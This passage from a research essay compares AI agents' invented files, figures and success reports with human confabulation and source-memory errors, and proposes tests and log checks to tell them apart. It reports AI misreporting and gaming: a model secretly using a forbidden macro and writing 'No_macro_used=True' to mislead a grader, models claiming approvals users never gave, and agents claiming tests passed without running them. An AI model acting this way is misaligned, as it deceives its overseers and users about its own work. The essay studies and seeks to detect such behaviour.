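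The descriptions also referred to deception and to an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model gave its figure, not earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive. That seems right, and it means that a model can register that its report is false without having planned to make a false one.

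The two philosophical accounts also differ on this case. Bernecker's condition isn't met if the model presents 491 as the tool's output, because the figure didn't depend on what the tool returned. On Michaelian's account, the model probably did not confabulate, because it can presumably do such a sum reliably. It used a sound figure but gave the wrong impression of where it came from, so it either made a source error or concealed the source.

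A case involving Claude Mythos Preview looks much more like deception. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. Descriptions of its activity mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote neither of these things. The activity matches the behaviour, since the line would be pointless unless someone believed it.

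Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 gives further examples from inspections of the model's internal activity. In some, the model registered that it was fabricating something and continued. In others, it claimed approvals the user had not given. These examples are good evidence that models sometimes register their own inventions, but they don't show how often.

### The descriptions can be wrong

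The system that describes a model's activity is also a language model, and it too invents details. Its description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors remained about as common throughout training. General themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several tokens.

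By that rule, the references to deception in the 491 case are fairly weak evidence, because they appeared at only one token. Researchers established the rule using checkable claims about the text a model was reading. They could not test whether the rule also holds for claims about what a model intends.

The descriptions might also mention deception because of the topic. When a tool returns 492 and somebody reports 491, people who write about it are likely to mention a mistake or a lie. The model that writes the descriptions might do the same, whether or not the model under study was deceiving anyone. Researchers could check this by having Opus 4.6 read a story in which a clerk misreports a figure. If the descriptions mentioned deception just as often, they would reflect the topic rather than the model's own conduct. Simpler detectors, trained on labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers,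 need the same check.

Lindsey says that Anthropic now uses monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their results are most convincing when another method gives the same answer, as in the 491 case.

### One model, several causes

The evidence doesn't support one answer for all invented resources. When a model gives the wrong owner for a new project, nothing suggests that it has identified the right owner or detected that the address is false. The agent that reported revenue of $32,000 had no sign that half the rows were missing. Neither case looks like deception, and the second may not be confabulation either.

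Made-up files are different because an agent that writes a substitute after a failed download usually has the failure message in its context and has just composed the text itself. Calling this a memory error would be odd. But when the agent reopens the file, the text appears as a tool result, so the same session could begin with deception or indifference and end with a source error. Similarly, some of Ackil and Zaragoza's witnesses later remembered their guesses as things they had seen.

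"All tests pass" could belong in any of these groups. A log can show that the agent ran no tests, but not whether the agent registered this when it wrote the report.

### A test to separate the causes

An experimenter could ask agents to write a report from several files, one of which is missing. Each agent would get an error when it tried to open that file, then do enough other work that the error was far back in the session. The experimenter would then tell half of the agents that the user can see the folder. The other half would get a similar sentence about an unrelated folder, so that a reminder about folders couldn't by itself explain any difference between the groups.

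Just before the agent writes its report, software would copy the session. The agent would write the report as usual in the original session and answer a neutral question in the copy about which files it had opened. The idea comes from *The MASK Benchmark*, which measures what a model believes separately from what it states.

| Cause of the invention | Answer in the copied session | Effect when the user can see the folder |
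|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The agent says it read the file | Little or none |
| Deception | The agent says the file is missing | Fewer inventions |
| Indifference | The agent says the file is missing | Little or none |

Suppose that 40 of 100 agents invent the file's contents when the user can't see the folder. In the copied sessions, 10 of those 40 say they read the file and 30 say it is missing. When the user can see the folder, only 15 of 100 agents invent the contents. The simplest explanation is that about 25 inventions depended on the user believing them, 10 were confabulations and 5 came from indifference.

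Some sessions would need to include the file, because models sometimes say "no" to almost everything. If agents said the file was missing just as often after reading it, their answers in the copied sessions wouldn't show whether they knew it was missing. The test also can't distinguish deception from every kind of indifference. An agent that is indifferent to the truth but trained to look competent would also invent less when the user could catch it.

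The sessions would also have to resemble real work, because an agent that treats the task as make-believe might supply the missing contents as part of the fiction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in Opus 4.6's internal activity that it often recognizes a test without saying so. They found such signs in only 2 of 50 ordinary Claude Code sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

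Finally, researchers could change what the model registers. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of the model's activity so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. When they converted the edit back into numbers and added it to the model's activity, Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often. The same technique could change "the file is missing" to "the file is present". If the agent's invented report stayed the same, the model had probably registered the absence without using it. That result would need repeating, because a similar edit to change the rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

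## Do the remedies for human source errors work on agents?

If agents invent things for the same reasons people do, measures that reduce the human errors should also help agents. But if they do help, that is only weak evidence of a shared cause, because a remedy can work without addressing the cause. For example, someone who photographs the front door after locking it has proof that they locked it, whether they tend to forget or to lie. A remedy that helps people but not agents is more informative, because it suggests that the causes differ.

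*Escape from illusion* (Dodson, Koutstaal and Schacter, 2000) reviews remedies that act mainly while people take in information, mainly while they remember it, or at both stages. For an agent, these stages correspond to receiving a tool result and writing its report.

### Asking where a detail came from

In 1989, Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson tested whether people make fewer source errors when asked about the source. As Nuest (1993) explains in *And That's the Way It Was*, people looked at a picture and then read a description of it. For half of them, the description mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Some people then answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. Others said whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. The misleading text caused errors on the yes-or-no test but not on the source test.

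The source monitoring framework attributes this to the evidence people use. An object mentioned in the text feels familiar, and that may be enough for people to answer "yes". When asked about the source, people look for more specific details, such as where the object stood in the room.

Lindsay and Johnson's first experiment had two weaknesses. People might have answered "yes" to objects they knew they had only read about, and the instructions for the source test may have told them that some objects appeared only in the text. A second experiment had the same results, even though its yes-or-no question was about what people "remember seeing" and its source test instructions included no such warning.

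Both experiments tested people soon after they had read the text. For a master's thesis, Nuest repeated the second experiment with a week's delay, and the source question still prevented the errors. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same contrast between the two tests in 128 older people. But the remedy does not always work so well. In *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, Blank and Launay (2014) cite studies in which people often claimed on a source test to have seen a detail that someone had only suggested. A detail can also come from both sources, so remembering it from the text doesn't rule out having seen it.

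The closest equivalent for agents is to make them name the tool result behind each claim. An open question such as "What is your source?" is risky because a model can invent a source, as LLaMA-2 7B did when it cited a nonexistent paper. Lindsay and Johnson instead gave people four answers to choose from. An agent could similarly choose among a tool result, the user's message, its own inference and no source, and give the number of any tool call it relied on. Software could then check that the call took place, though not yet that its result supports the claim.

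Sethi and colleagues tested a similar remedy by making a model state whether retrieval had succeeded, which nearly eliminated dishonest answers. By contrast, when Yuan and colleagues asked models whether skills existed, the models rejected real and invented names alike. The pattern resembles the human one, in that asking where information came from worked better than asking whether something was real. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, and the first included no working tools.

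A fair comparison would use the same agent sessions and change only the question. Half the agents would say whether the file config/settings.json exists, and the other half would say whether a tool, the user or the agent itself supplied that path. Some of the paths would have to be real, just as some of the objects Lindsay and Johnson asked about were in the picture.

### Warnings and their limits

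In *Associative false recognition occurs without strategic criterion shifts*, Gallo, Roediger and McDermott (2001) tested warnings with lists of related words, which lead people to "remember" a theme word, such as "needle", that was not on the list. One group got no warning. Some of the other participants learned about the effect before studying the lists and the rest only afterwards, and all of them tried to avoid it.

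The early warning considerably reduced false recognition. The late warning helped when none of the lists had included their theme word, but had little effect when half of them had.

This difference suggests that the late warning works by letting people reject any word that sums up a list, without consulting their memory. They can do this when no list contains its theme word, but when half the lists do, they have to remember which ones, and the warning doesn't help with that. Gallo and colleagues conclude that these false memories don't come from a lax standard of evidence. Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *False alarms about false memories*, had already pointed out that the false memories remain common when fully informed people apply a very strict standard. Miller, Guerin and Wolford (2011), in *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm*, later re-examined whether warnings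 have so little effect.

Late warnings work better against misleading information from someone else. Blank and Launay combined 25 studies in which people witnessed an event, encountered false details about it and received a warning just before a memory test. On average, the warning cut the influence of the false details by more than half and barely impaired people's memory for other details.

The warnings ranged from a hint that an account might contain mistakes to a statement of exactly which detail was false. In a 1993 study, Wright gave one of the most specific warnings, telling people that the woman in the slides had no cereal with her breakfast, and this almost eliminated the effect. Warnings also seemed to work especially well when researchers explained why they had planted the false details.

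Late warnings may help witnesses more than people who study word lists because a witness's false memory comes from a particular text, which the witness can become suspicious of. People who falsely remember "needle" from a list thought of the word themselves. An agent that guesses a file's contents also produces the guess itself, so the word lists are the closer comparison.

Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to make up a value, and the results followed a similar pattern. The instruction helped when a simple rule was enough, as after an error message, but not when the agent first had to notice that data were missing.

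However, very specific warnings can fail with agents. When Dip and colleagues' software told open models which number had failed a check, the models gave wrong numbers almost as often as without the warning, unless the instructions also allowed "cannot be determined". A witness who rejects a false detail may still remember the true one, but these agents had no correct number to give instead. The comparison therefore shows more about what agents do without an acceptable alternative than about how they handle warnings.

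None of these experiments compared an instruction given before the tool result with one given just before the report. If agents resemble people studying word lists, the earlier instruction should work better, perhaps because the agent would count the rows as they arrive.

### A treatment for confabulating patients

The best evidence on treating confabulation itself comes from a trial by Triviño and colleagues at a hospital in Granada. They studied 20 patients with brain injuries who had been confabulating for at least three months without improving. Ten received the treatment immediately. The other ten waited three weeks, and then five of them received it. The other five had left the hospital by then.

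The treatment consisted of nine sessions over three weeks, and each session had the same steps:

1. The patient learned 12 items, such as words, pictures of objects, news stories, or photographs of the patient and the therapist. In some sessions, the patient also had to imagine an object or a celebrity.
2. The patient recalled the items immediately and again ten minutes later, with hints if necessary. "I don't remember" was an acceptable answer.
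3. For each item, the patient said whether they had seen, heard or imagined it, and whether it came from the therapist or from themselves.
4. After each round of recall, the therapist pointed out every error and showed the original material again. The therapist also told the patient to think before answering, because "not answering is better than guessing".

The treatment therefore combined source questions, warnings and feedback, and the trial can't show which mattered most. The table gives average scores on a test that had no feedback and used different material from the treatment. The highest possible number of correct answers was 72.

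| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Errors about the source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

The treated patients left about as many questions unanswered as before, but replaced confabulations with correct answers. The five patients treated after waiting also improved, to an average of 11.0 confabulations.

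The drop in source errors is harder to interpret, because a patient who invents fewer items has fewer to attribute to the wrong source. The share of source judgements that were correct rose from about 51% to 76% in the treated group and stayed just under half in the waiting group.

### Did the gains spread and last?

The patients also improved on other tests. Among the 15 who eventually had the treatment, false answers in an interview about their lives and general knowledge fell from 17.4 to 7.4. On a recognition test, they recognized about as many of the 16 studied words as before (12.6, then 13.2) but wrongly accepted fewer new ones (12.5, then 7.4). They had become better at telling old words from new, whereas the warning in Reinitz and colleagues' experiment only made students more cautious.

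The patients still had severe memory loss and, after a delay, could recall only about two of the 16 words unaided. This supports the view that confabulation and forgetting are separate problems.

The patients' everyday lives improved too. All 20 had been acting on their confabulations, for example by trying to leave for work. After the treatment, two of 15 still did so, but only occasionally. Relatives reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision.

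The evidence that the gains lasted is much weaker, because only five patients returned for a later test. Three averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, one had none after nine months, and one had six after 18 months. Triviño and colleagues say the effect persisted beyond 18 months, but this claim depends on a single patient.

The trial was also small, and the order of treatment was not randomized. The hospital assigned patients in turn and later by where they lived. The waiting patients had no comparable sessions with a therapist, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention. Triviño and colleagues suggest that the waiting patients got worse because nobody systematically corrected their confabulations. But they had taken the same test three weeks earlier, and half-remembered items may have encouraged them to guess.

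### Can training do the same for agents?

Triviño and colleagues argue that patients could not have regained a destroyed ability in three weeks. More likely, the patients could still check their memories, but nothing prompted them to. Some models also seem to have information they don't use. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 detected far more inserted text when Wang and colleagues asked about it in the right way.

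However, feedback during a conversation has not produced a comparable improvement. In Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair test, feedback removed the models' overall bias but did not make them better at telling sources apart.

Training more closely resembles a course of treatment, because it changes the model's later behaviour. When Yin and colleagues trained a model to report that a tool was missing, it invented fewer tools but also became worse at tasks that required tools. The patients' correct answers, by contrast, almost doubled. Gains can also disappear in a later model, as OpenAI's gains on missing charts did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

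Triviño and colleagues think that consistent feedback is essential. They based their treatment partly on two earlier single-patient studies. In one, a patient pressed a clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, and after 51 sessions he was also confabulating less. In the other, a patient compared confabulations recorded in a diary with what had happened, and improved after 76 sessions. Both patients received systematic feedback. Correcting patients only occasionally seems to reinforce confabulation.

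Developers who reward honest reports face a similar problem if a model does the scoring. In the sample of agents' claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the person found 63 unsupported, but the model acting as judge accepted 37 of these and rejected only 26. Suppose that training gave one point for an accepted claim, took one away for a rejected claim, and gave nothing for admitting that the work was not done. The expected score for an unsupported claim would be

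37/63 − 26/63 ≈ 0.17.

Inventing a result would therefore still score higher than admitting the truth. The penalty would have to exceed 37/26, or about 1.4 points, for honesty to score higher. The sample was not representative, so these rates are only illustrative, but they show how a lenient judge could undo the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose.

### Checking claims against the log

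The treatment depended on the therapist knowing the right answers, so the personal sessions included no imagined items, which the therapist could not have checked. Outside the clinic, relatives can rarely prove that a memory is false, and a patient may defend one confabulation with another.

An agent's log is the kind of record that relatives lack. Ordinary software writes it as the agent makes each tool call, so checking a claim against the log doesn't rely on the agent's memory, judgement or honesty. Such a check catches both mistakes and lies, so it reveals little about why the agent invented something.

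Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite several 2026 systems that link claims to evidence. TRACER creates provenance records as the agent writes, tying each claim to the tool result that supports it. LEDGER builds a graph of claims and evidence for people who audit a session. HANSEL extracts evidence from an agent's web browsing so that a user can check it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple matching to check agents' claims, including claims about what an agent had not done. If a claim named a file or command, software looked for the first log entry that contained the name. A claim such as "I did not modify the config" counted as supported if no entry involved that file. A complete log can therefore confirm that an agent did not do something, which few patients could prove about themselves.

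These rules decided 45.2% of the verdicts. The lenient model decided another 52.8%, so more than half of the checking still depended on a model's judgement. Matching names can also mislead, because a claim to have fixed a fault in login.py could match an entry in which the agent only read the file.

Claims about results are particularly hard to trace, and they made up 32.0% of the total. A log supports "the bug is fixed" only if it contains both the repair and a test of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that programs should mark any such claim when the log contains no test. A stricter program could accept "All tests pass" only if the log shows a successful test run after the agent's last change to the code.

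Numbers cause a different problem because the log may not be enough to check them. According to one report, the agent had modified 39 files, but the log showed only a handful of edits and a commit (a saved set of changes). Someone would have to inspect the commit to check the number.

Showing people the evidence may not be enough for them to catch an agent's errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which an interface designed to help people find agents' errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. Software can instead act on a failed check. Dip and colleagues' software withheld suspect numbers, which nearly eliminated the open models' wrong answers. Asking models to do the checking did much more harm, because the GPT-5.6 models that ran the check themselves lost most of their correct answers when the service was working properly.

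A log also can't show whether a tool returned everything it should have. A simple comparison with the log would not catch the false revenue total of $32,000, for example. Similarly, if an agent writes a substitute for a missing document and then reopens it, a provenance record could correctly link the agent's claims to that file. The record would expose the invention only if it also traced the file to the command that created it.
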